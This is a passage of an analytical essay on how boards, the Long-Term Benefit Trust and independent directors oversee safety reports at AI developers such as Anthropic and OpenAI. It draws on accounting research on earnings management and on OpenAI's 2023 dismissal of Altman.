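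The Trust may have other powers over these reports. *The Filing*, an article on the blogging site DEV Community, says the Trust can request an external review of a risk report, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular safety briefings. If so, the Trust could get an opinion on the report from reviewers that management had not chosen alone. However, a blog post is weak evidence of what the policy contains.

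The Trust's main power is to choose directors, and this power works slowly. In its original description of the Trust, Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with long-range issues rather than day-to-day decisions. For example, they would make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. The trustees could replace directors who tolerated a misleading risk report, but they would have to find out about it first.

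Opinions differ on how well suited the trustees are to this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, describes them as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety and other fields. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, also names a safety and risk committee of the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He therefore knows an industry in which regulators examine the trial data behind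 a company's claims. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they may rely more than Kolter and Christiano do on others to explain test results. The Reuters report does not describe what the committee can see or stop.

### How the December 2025 study graded board oversight

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board-level oversight of risk, the same as the South Korean internet company Naver. Anthropic got 25%, because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, got 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues also scored the companies on having an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic got 75% for its Trust, Google DeepMind got 10%, and the other ten got zero.

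These grades show whether a company has written a commitment into its safety framework, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Naver scored well because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. But it scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, so the framework guarantees directors little information on which to base that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% for reporting, and xAI scored zero.

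A company can also have a clear procedure that doesn't involve its board. Meta scored 75% for setting out how it decides whether to develop or release a model, including who decides and on what grounds, but received a low grade for board oversight.

Anthropic would probably score higher than 25% today, because its new committee addresses the main criticism behind that score and its board and Trust now have a vote on some risk reports. OpenAI's committee has more formal power than its framework suggests. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, so it does not mention the power to halt a release when a model is below the thresholds. Final responsibility for xAI now presumably lies with the directors of SpaceX, whose oversight the study did not assess.

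### Briefings, delays and corrections

A company that says its board oversees safety may mean that the directors receive briefings, that they can stop a release, or that they can correct a public report. A board committee can have any one of these powers without the others.

A right to briefings lets directors ask about a result, but it does not oblige anyone to act on what they learn. Suppose a director in the earlier example learns that the model scored 52 and then 63. If the committee's only power is to receive briefings, the director can object, have the objection recorded in the minutes, or resign, and the company can still publish only the 52. The briefing might also protect the executives, who could later say that the board knew.

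The power to stop a release is much stronger. OpenAI's committee could refuse to release the model until the system card included both scores. The executives would probably rather add a sentence than delay the release by a week, so the committee might only have to hint that it would use this power. But holding back a product worth billions of dollars over the wording of a document is a drastic step. Directors who believe the model itself is safe may not be willing to take it, and the executives may know that.

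This leverage also shrinks once the model is on sale. If the committee learned about the missing score of 63 a month after launch, it would have to argue that publishing the score was a safeguard it could require. That argument would be fairly convincing for a model that can break into computers, since other companies need to know what to defend against. It would be weaker if the omission had only made OpenAI look more careful than it was.

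A power to correct reports would be less disruptive than a power to delay a launch, because the launch could go ahead while the directors corrected the system card. To use it well, they would need to see the draft, compare it with the underlying results, and be able to issue a correction after publication. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have given its directors this power over system cards. Anthropic's approval rule comes closest, because a board that can reject a risk report can also ask for a better one. However, the rule applies only to some risk reports, and directors who approve the full version may not check the redacted version that the public reads.

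Directors who can edit safety reports might also use that power to remove embarrassing results. A company could reduce this danger by letting the committee add to a report but not cut anything, or by letting it publish its own note alongside the report. A note would also show outsiders that the directors and managers had disagreed. At present, a committee can delay a model for a month without the public learning that it did so, or why. When O'Brien interviewed Kolter in 2025, Kolter would not say whether his committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

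## Do independent directors reduce the manipulation of company accounts?

Few AI developers have a safety committee, so outsiders cannot yet measure how such committees affect safety reports. Company accounts are the closest comparison with a large body of evidence. As with system cards, managers prepare them from records that outsiders cannot see and have reasons to want good results, while independent directors supervise the process. Thousands of listed companies publish accounts every year, so researchers can compare many boards.

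These researchers look for earnings management, in which managers use their discretion in accounting or business decisions to make reported profit look the way they want. Some of it is fraud, but much of it is legal, such as an optimistic but defensible estimate of how many customers will pay their bills.

### How researchers estimate manipulation

A company's profit for the year usually differs from the cash that the business generated, and the total difference is called accruals. If the company delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. Accountants also subtract some costs, such as future repairs under warranty, before the company pays them. Many accruals depend on estimates, so a finance chief can raise this year's profit without selling more, for example by assuming that fewer machines will break.

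Outsiders cannot tell from the accounts which estimates were honest. Researchers therefore calculate the accruals they would expect from a company of that kind and treat the rest as suspect. The usual tool is the modified Jones model:

TA / A = a × (1 / A) + b × (ΔREV − ΔREC) / A + c × (PPE / A) + e

TA is total accruals for the year, and A is total assets at the start of the year. ΔREV is the change in sales, ΔREC is the change in what customers owe, and PPE is the value of property, plant and equipment. Researchers commonly estimate a, b and c by fitting the equation to companies in the same industry and year. The residual, e, is the part of a company's accruals that the equation does not explain. Researchers call it discretionary accruals, or sometimes abnormal accruals.

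The model includes sales because a growing company usually has more unpaid bills and larger stocks of goods. It subtracts the rise in customers' debts because sales on credit are easy to inflate, for instance by shipping goods in December that a customer wanted in March. It includes equipment because accountants deduct wear from profit although no cash leaves the company, so c is normally negative.

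A fast-growing company might have assets of $1,000 million, including equipment worth $400 million, and sales that rose by $400 million after subtracting the rise in customers' debts. If b is 0.10 and c is −0.05, the sales term adds $40 million and the equipment term subtracts $20 million. The first term is tiny for a company of this size and can be ignored, so predicted accruals are $20 million. If actual accruals are $60 million, a researcher would treat the other $40 million, or 4% of assets, as discretionary. If the company reported a profit of $90 million, almost half of it may be the result of manipulation.

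The $40 million may have a legitimate explanation that the equation leaves out, such as the company building up its stocks before launching a product or giving a large customer longer to pay. The model can also miss manipulation. If every company in an industry inflates its profits in the same way, the inflation becomes part of the model's estimate of normal, and no single company stands out.

Managers can also use their discretion to inform investors. A finance chief who knows that a customer is about to go bankrupt may write off the debt early, which creates an unusual accrual but makes the accounts more accurate. For this reason, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, could not tell whether a good director would want smaller or larger discretionary accruals. Instead of estimating these with the modified Jones model, they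 measured how closely a company's accruals matched its cash flows in the previous, current and following years.

Random error in the measure makes a real effect of directors harder to find, but error that varies with the type of board is a more serious problem because it can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. In Armstrong and colleagues' sample, companies that already had a majority of independent directors in 2000 were larger and older than the rest, and their share prices were less volatile. Young companies that grow in bursts often have unusual accruals for legitimate reasons, so they could appear to manipulate their accounts more than older companies even if their directors made no difference.

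### Comparing companies with different boards

Studies of fraud avoid part of this problem, because a regulator has already identified the suspect accounts. Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition...*, compared 75 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of fraud with 75 companies with no known fraud. He used a logit regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics at once. The companies without fraud had significantly higher percentages of outside directors (directors who did not work for the company).

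Having an audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud. According to Wang et al.'s summary of the study, fraud was less likely when the outside directors owned more of the company's shares, had served longer and sat on fewer other boards. The last two results suggest that it helps if directors know the company and have time for it.

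Beasley's study unavoidably misses frauds that the SEC did not catch. It would understate the benefit of outside directors if they make fraud more likely to come to light, since boards with many of them would then be overrepresented among the accused companies, and overstate it if they merely help a company look respectable and avoid attention. The finding on audit committees is also uncertain, because in the same year Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney studied 96 companies that had faced SEC action for manipulating earnings and did find that companies with an audit committee were less likely to face it.

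*Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002) found that companies had smaller abnormal accruals when more of the audit committee, or more of the whole board, was independent. When companies made either body less independent, their abnormal accruals rose sharply. These changes are stronger evidence than the comparison between companies, because lasting differences such as industry can't explain them. But the drop in independence and the rise in accruals could still have a common cause. For example, a chief executive whose business is failing may push out awkward directors and inflate profits in the same year.

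In a working-paper version of the study, Klein found a significant relation between audit committee independence and earnings management only where independent directors made up less than a majority of the committee. Fully independent committees, which new American rules required, did not differ significantly from those with only an independent majority. This suggests that having an independent majority matters more than removing every insider. Klein also found less earnings management when a large outside shareholder sat on the committee, and more when the chief executive sat on the committee that set executive pay.

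Directors' knowledge and effort also seem to matter. Xie, Davidson and DaDalt (2003), in *Earnings management and corporate governance*, found smaller discretionary accruals at companies whose directors had corporate or financial backgrounds and whose boards and audit committees met more often. However, frequent meetings may be a sign of an already diligent company, so requiring more of them might not reduce manipulation.

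Companies with more independent boards tend to manage their earnings less, according to two papers that pooled the results of dozens of such studies: *Corporate governance and earnings management* (García-Meca and Sánchez-Ballesta, 2009) and *Audit Quality, Corporate Governance, and Earnings Management* (Lin and Hwang, 2010). Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it cannot remove an error that the studies share, and many of them use the same doubtful measure of manipulation. Journals are also more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, which would make independent directors look more effective than they are.

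Larcker, Richardson and Tuna (2007) found much less encouraging results in *Corporate Governance, Accounting Outcomes, and Organizational Performance*. They combined many measures of governance, including board composition, into a smaller set of indices. The indices had a mixed relation to abnormal accruals and little relation to restatements, which are companies' public corrections of errors in earlier accounts.

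Athanasakou and Olsson cite this study in *Corporate Governance and Earnings Quality* when they call the evidence on governance and earnings quality weak and inconsistent. They think the problem is more fundamental than poor measurement, because theory does not predict a single direction of causation, or even whether better governance should go with better or worse earnings quality. A company whose business is very hard to account for might recruit strong directors for that reason, and its accounts would still be worse than those of a supermarket with an inattentive board.

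The pooled studies and the sceptics could both be right if independent directors reduce manipulation only slightly on average and their effect depends heavily on circumstances. A small effect could be detectable when researchers combine dozens of studies but not in any single study. It would also give little reason to expect much from any one company's board.

### What happens when a rule changes the board

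None of these comparisons shows that independent directors improve a company's accounts, because honest companies may attract more independent directors. A candidate with a reputation to protect may refuse to join a company whose accounts look suspect.

Armstrong and colleagues studied the effects of a 2003 rule in which the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required most of their listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. About 30% of the companies in the study did not have one in 2000. Between 2000 and 2004, the average share of independent directors at those companies rose from 40% to 58%, while at the companies that already complied it rose only from 72% to 74%. The second group shows what would probably have happened to the first without the rule.

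Some companies added more independent directors than the rule required, possibly because they already wanted to be more open. To exclude these voluntary additions, the researchers calculated the smallest change that would make each company comply. A board of five with two independent directors needed one more, or 20% of the board. A board of twenty with eight needed three more, or 15%. The researchers used this required change to predict how much each board's independence would rise, then tested whether companies with a larger predicted rise became more transparent.

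The main measure of information asymmetry, the difference between what well-informed and other investors know, came from share trading. Dealers quote a higher price when they sell a share than when they buy one, partly to protect themselves against traders who know something they don't. The measure is the part of the price gap that provides this protection. Companies that had to change raised their share of independent directors by an average of 18 percentage points, and a rise of that size reduced the measure by about 6%.

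That is a small part of the change in the price gap over those years. Judging by the researchers' averages, its protective part fell by about 67% at the companies that already complied and 71% at the others, partly because the exchanges had begun to quote share prices in decimals. Because a small error in adjusting for such a large fall could affect the result, the researchers repeated the test using each company's rank instead of the size of its price gap, and the result held.

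Other reforms introduced around the same time as the exchanges' rule could also explain the fall in information asymmetry. Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues compared 328 companies that had to obey the exchanges' rule with 328 similar companies that were exempt because one owner or group controlled them. Both groups had to obey the Act. Information asymmetry fell more at the companies that also had to change their boards, which makes it likelier that the board changes caused the difference.

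Companies that had to add independent directors began to publish profit forecasts more often, and more financial analysts followed them. But Armstrong and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of their accruals, so more disclosure doesn't necessarily mean less manipulation. Each additional profit forecast even gives a company another target it could miss, and so another reason to adjust its accounts.

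Some of the improvement seems to have come before the new directors joined. For seven of the eight measures the researchers could follow over time, more than half of the change had occurred by 2002, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. Among the companies that changed their boards late, the number of analysts and the quality of accruals improved mainly in the earlier years. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these companies may have had to become more open to attract directors, but they are cautious because each company chose when to comply.

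Of the companies that had to change their boards, 308 enlarged them, mostly by adding independent directors, and 145 shrank them, mostly by removing insiders and people with ties to the company. Information asymmetry fell more at the companies that enlarged their boards, perhaps because a newcomer who knows little about a business asks for more explanation than a long-serving director. Here too the companies chose their own method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

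The most direct test of whether the same reforms reduced manipulation is Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015), *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?*. According to SMU's *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management* (2014), a news item from the university where two of the researchers worked, the sample covered 1,587 companies from 2000 to 2005. On average, companies that had to add independent directors did not reduce earnings management significantly compared with the others. But earnings management did fall at companies where directors could easily obtain information about the business. The results were similar for audit committee independence and for other measures of manipulation.

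The university's headline is much more positive than the average result. Still, failing to find an average effect does not prove there was none, particularly with such a noisy measure. The result for companies whose information was easy to obtain also deserves some caution, because researchers who divide companies into enough groups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance. It does have some independent support. *Regulatory Reforms on Independent Directors and Earnings Management of Listed Firms* covers 305 companies in Thailand from 2007 to 2011 and reports the same pattern, with no overall difference but a significant fall in manipulation where information was easy to obtain.

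Amin and Cumming (2023), in *Regulatory reforms, board independence and earnings quality*, studied reforms that Singapore and Vietnam introduced in 2012. Their main result concerns companies that had adopted the changes voluntarily and whose independent directors were better educated and had served for a suitable length of time. The result is therefore better evidence about companies that wanted such directors than about those that a regulator had to push to appoint them.

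Studies of forced board changes should count for more than simple comparisons because they come closer to an experiment. They suggest that independent directors can make companies disclose more, but that independence alone does little to stop manipulation when directors cannot easily find out what is happening.

### When managers manipulate something else

Managers who can no longer manipulate the accounts can still raise reported profit by changing how they run the business, which researchers call real earnings management. Suppose the finance chief in the earlier example gives up the $40 million of discretionary accruals because the audit committee is watching too closely. The company can reach the same profit by postponing $40 million of research, or by offering discounts in December to bring forward sales from the next year. The accounts are now accurate, but the company may be worse off,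 and the directors have no false figure to correct. They would have to show that the research was worth doing, and managers can nearly always give a respectable reason for a budget cut.

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of American finance chiefs. Most said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research or advertising, to meet a profit target. Fewer said they would use accounting choices. The survey may exaggerate the difference, since it is easier to admit to cutting advertising than to choosing a convenient accounting estimate, but it shows that many managers would harm the business to meet a target.

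The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offered a chance to see whether companies replace one method with the other. The Act and the exchanges' rules made audit committees fully independent, among many other changes. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased after it.

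Cohen and colleagues also looked at companies that had barely reached an important profit target, where manipulation is most likely to have made the difference. These companies used fewer accruals and more real earnings management after the Act than similar companies had before it. This makes a deliberate switch more plausible, because a general change in business conditions would be less likely to produce this pattern at companies that barely hit a target.

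Other researchers dispute that managers switched from manipulating accruals to real earnings management. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that both fell soon after the reforms. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accrual manipulation later returned to its old level. The two studies agree that companies manipulated accruals less at first. If the later study is right, the more worrying problem is that this improvement did not last.

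Neither result isolates the effect of directors, because the scandals had frightened managers and the Act changed more than the make-up of boards. Cohen and colleagues also found that the rise in accrual manipulation before the Act coincided with a rise in the proportion of executives' pay that came as stock and options, so the incentive to manipulate may have changed as much as the supervision did.

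### Do these findings apply to safety evaluations?

A developer that stops testing at a convenient score, or publishes the lowest of several, uses discretion much as a finance chief does with accounting estimates. Klein's results suggest that independent directors help most when they replace insiders who control a committee. OpenAI made that kind of change when it removed the insiders from its safety committee. If company accounts are a good guide, this probably improved oversight more than removing the last executive from an otherwise independent committee would have. Xie and colleagues' results also support appointing directors who have run safety evaluations, since that experience is the closest equivalent to a financial background.

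Safety evaluation differs from accounting in important ways, however, starting with its standards. Accountants have common rules for when to record a sale, so a director can ask whether the company followed them. No equally settled rule determines how many attempts a model should get at a cybersecurity challenge, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure success differently. A director who objected to either measure would be disputing a judgment, usually with managers who know more about the subject.

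The lack of standards also gives directors more to do. A committee could set the number of attempts before a test begins, require the same measure for the next model, and make management explain any change. An audit committee has fewer such choices to make because accounting rules already settle many of them. Independent directors might therefore improve safety reports more than they improve accounts, provided they understand the tests well enough to choose sensible rules.

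The lack of common standards also makes it harder to find out whether directors succeed. In principle, researchers could build a counterpart to the Jones model that predicts an AI model's score on a dangerous task from its general ability. Suppose that models of similar ability usually answer about 60 of 100 questions on laboratory work correctly, and a developer reports that its model answered 45. The gap of 15 would correspond to discretionary accruals.

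It would have the same weakness, because the developer might have honestly removed dangerous biology papers from the training data. It would also be much harder to estimate. Armstrong and colleagues had board data for more than 1,800 companies with comparable accounts, while the review of safety practices described earlier covered nine developers that did not run the same tests.

Another difference is that listed companies must have outside auditors examine their accounts, so the research on accounts measures what directors achieve with auditors' help. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies paid their auditors more when required to make both the board and the audit committee more independent, which suggests that directors exert some of their influence by demanding more thorough audits. A safety committee has no equally well-established profession to call on. Unless external evaluators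 can fill that role, directors of AI developers will probably achieve less than the accounting studies suggest.

Mistakes in accounts also tend to come out eventually. If the finance chief in the example counts $40 million that customers never pay, the company must sooner or later record the loss. But if a developer reports a score of 52 in its system card and omits a 63, the omission can stay hidden until someone repeats the test or misuses the model in a way that reveals its ability.

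When a listed company finds a serious error in its past accounts, it has to restate them. Restatements and fraud cases show researchers which accounts were wrong, and they give directors a reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that outside directors can lose board seats after such revelations. AI developers sometimes correct or update system cards, but there is no comparable public register of misleading ones. A director who approves a flattering card is therefore less likely to be exposed than one who approves false accounts.

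Company accounts and safety disclosures also have different readers. Investors can lose money on false accounts, so they pay analysts to read them, and some sue. Klein's finding about large shareholders on audit committees fits this, since such a shareholder wants to know what the company is worth. The people a dangerous model might hurt often own no shares in its developer and have no say in choosing its directors. Shareholders might even prefer to keep an alarming result out of the news, at least until they have sold their shares.

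Most of these differences suggest a weaker effect in AI; the main exception is the looser standards. The finding about information also suggests a weaker effect. If independent directors reduce manipulation only where information is easy to obtain, they face a hard task at a company whose evidence consists of technical logs and long transcripts. The 6% fall in information asymmetry is not a forecast for system cards, because it describes share trading and has no equivalent in safety testing.

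Displacement, or switching from one method of manipulation to another, could be a more serious problem for safety reports than for accounts. A company that cuts research to meet a profit target usually harms its later performance, whereas a developer that drops an expensive safety test saves money immediately and may also avoid a bad result. The evidence that companies switched methods after Sarbanes-Oxley is disputed, but the temptation to switch is stronger when switching has no drawback for the company.

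A safety committee might order management to publish every run of the laboratory test from the earlier example. For the next model, the testers could replace half of the 100 questions with harder ones, get a score of 48, and publish every run, so the system card would match the record. But if the new model would have scored 70 on the old questions, seven points more than its predecessor, a reader comparing the two cards would wrongly think that the danger had fallen.

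The testers may have had a good reason to change the questions, because a test becomes useless once models answer nearly everything correctly. Directors could allow the change but protect readers by requiring results from both tests for one release. The card would then show 70 on the old questions beside 48 on the new ones. If management wants to drop a test altogether, the committee could ask for a final run on the new model before agreeing.

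Developers can also respond by changing the model instead of the test. In accounting, this is the harmful kind of response, since managers damage the business to improve a figure. In AI, it may be what the public wants if the developer lowers the score by removing a dangerous ability. But a developer could also train the model to refuse the test questions while leaving it willing to answer similar ones. To tell the two apart, directors would need someone to test the model on questions that the developer's training team had never seen.

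## Can directors be independent of investors and founders?

Most of the accounting studies use a formal definition of independence, based mainly on employment, financial and family ties. A director who studied with the chief executive, owes him the board seat or has praised the company for years can still meet that definition.

### Independent on paper

In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the Fortune 100, a list of America's largest companies, from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director and chief executive as tied if they had at least two links, which could be a shared university, home region, military service, academic discipline or industry, or a connection through a third person. Under the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were independent when social ties were also considered.

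Chief executives earned more at companies whose boards failed only the stricter independence test, and they were less likely to be dismissed for poor results. These findings concern pay and dismissal, not disclosure, and a shared academic discipline is a rough sign of friendship. Still, a director who hesitates to dismiss a friend will probably also hesitate to accuse that friend of hiding a safety test result.

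AI developers would find it hard to avoid directors with ties to investors or founders, because few people know how to run a safety evaluation and many of them have worked at the same companies. Christiano's years at OpenAI, for example, make him less of an outsider. But a committee with no experience in the field would be easier to mislead.

Companies may also choose directors who already think well of them. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied stock analysts who became independent directors of companies they had covered, so their earlier opinions were on record. About 82% of these analysts' recommendations had been to buy the shares, compared with 57% of other analysts' recommendations. The appointed analysts had shown little skill in judging companies, so their insight does not explain the appointments. The companies that appointed them were also more likely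 to have managers on the nominating committee, which suggests that management influenced the choice, although enthusiasts may also be more willing to accept a seat.

Former analysts are a small group, and no one has done a similar study of safety committees. The equivalent would be for a developer to appoint a researcher who had often called its tests thorough. The developer could truthfully describe this person as an independent expert.

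*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the proportion of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office, which averaged nearly half at the American companies studied. Where it was higher, chief executives earned more and their jobs depended less on performance. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was a better sign of close supervision than the total number of independent directors. The pattern may partly reflect success, since a chief executive who does well stays longer, sees more directors replaced and earns the board's trust. But it also suggests a weakness in the 2003 exchange rules, because the directors companies added to comply often joined after the chief executive.

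By this measure, the boards of founder-led companies are almost entirely co-opted. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since it began, so every other director joined after him. The measure does not distinguish directors chosen by the founder from those chosen by an outside body, and that difference matters at AI developers.

*Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2020) found that independent directors of start-ups with venture capital were most likely to join after the second round of funding. Founders and investors share control of the board at that stage, and the independent director often has the deciding vote. By the fourth round, investors hold a majority of the seats. Ewens and Malenko think independent directors at these companies mainly mediate and advise.

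A director who mediates disputes between founders and investors needs the trust of both. But founders and investors may agree about a system card if both want a good launch before the next funding round, which would leave the director with no dispute to mediate.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board in November 2023 was designed to be independent of investors. It belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Three of its six members worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were D'Angelo, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

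On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Three of these four directors had joined the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019, which fits the findings of Coles and colleagues. But Altman was already on the board at that time and may have helped choose some of them.

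Toner gave examples in a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

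Hagey (2025) described two incidents of this kind in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the panel approved it. The outside directors heard about the test from an employee in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman and Brockman had not mentioned it.

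If Hagey's account is right, the board had the same problem as the directors in the earlier example, whose executives told them only that the model was below High. Toner discovered the discrepancy because she asked for the record instead of accepting the summary. In the Indian case, the directors needed an employee who was willing to talk.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, and the transcript later became public. He said that the outside directors had asked him to collect evidence, and that he had sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said he did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the allegations disappear. He also said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.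 Several directors had left earlier in 2023.

The testimony also helps Altman's side. Sutskever said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

Investors could not vote these directors out, but they had other means of pressure. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff, many of whom held valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Of the four directors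 who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Money cannot have been the only reason employees supported Altman. Many admired him, and the directors had given them almost no explanation for removing him. But employees were also about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and the company's collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without the people who supported him.

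As part of the settlement, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but no full report. The two directors who oversaw the investigation, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back to the company.

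Taylor and Summers answered Toner in *The Economist* that May. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the underlying model had been available for more than eight months. This makes the board's ignorance of the launch look less serious, but it does not address the complaint about safety processes, and that complaint is more relevant to system cards. WilmerHale's conclusion does not contradict that complaint, because directors can stop trusting a chief executive's statements about safety reviews without believing that a particular product is dangerous.

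The episode is only one case, and the directors might have won if they had explained themselves, warned Microsoft and had a permanent successor ready. Still, it shows that a board needs support from people who have no vote. The dispute also worried investors elsewhere. Time reports that Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

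### Who elects the directors now?

At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. The foundation's board chooses its own members, and almost all of them also sit on the for-profit board, so the directors largely decide whether they stay in office. This protects them better from investors than from Altman, who is also a director.

A stock market listing could strain this arrangement. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

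Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the next day the company announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its five classes of shares separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
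| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

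Ordinary investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that two of the three seats in the general vote would go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair.

The Trust has a majority of the board seats, but Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of its four seats requires additional approval. The Trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and would have to act through the directors it elects. Those directors would then need to persuade the staff and the company's suppliers, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

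The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq permits this because the Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some of the usual rules, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. Her seat on the committee deserves some attention, given what Cohen and colleagues found about nominating committees that include managers. However, a right to be notified is much weaker than a veto, and the managers in their study could influence the choice of directors far more directly.

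The directors' independence from shareholders also depends on who can overrule the Trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe and planned to raise the required majority over time. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

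AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found the thresholds in the company's pre-listing charter. Stockholders could override the Trust with either 85% of the general voting power or all three of the following: 75% of the founders' shares, half of the earliest class of preferred shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Both routes were difficult but not impossible if nearly all stockholders opposed the trustees.

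The listing changed who has the most influence. Without the founders, public shareholders have less than half of the general vote, so they could not win one alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Class E, which gives employees a say on limited matters, is presumably part of that arrangement.

This gives a formal vote to employees, the group that did most to bring Altman back at OpenAI. Employees may be more willing than investors to defend a cautious board, because they know the technology and many joined Anthropic for its mission. But they also own shares and work for the founders. If the Trust's directors removed Amodei over a misleading risk report, the staff might side with him, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

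According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' Class F share, and with it their control, disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. After the Class F share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for shareholders to replace many of them at once.

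Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no comparable trust. Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 because his shares carry ten votes each, so he can decide every board election. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes. The Straits Times reported that SpaceX's listing in 2026 also concentrated power with Musk. An independent director at any of these companies can oppose the founders but depends on them for re-election.

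### What investors want from a safety report

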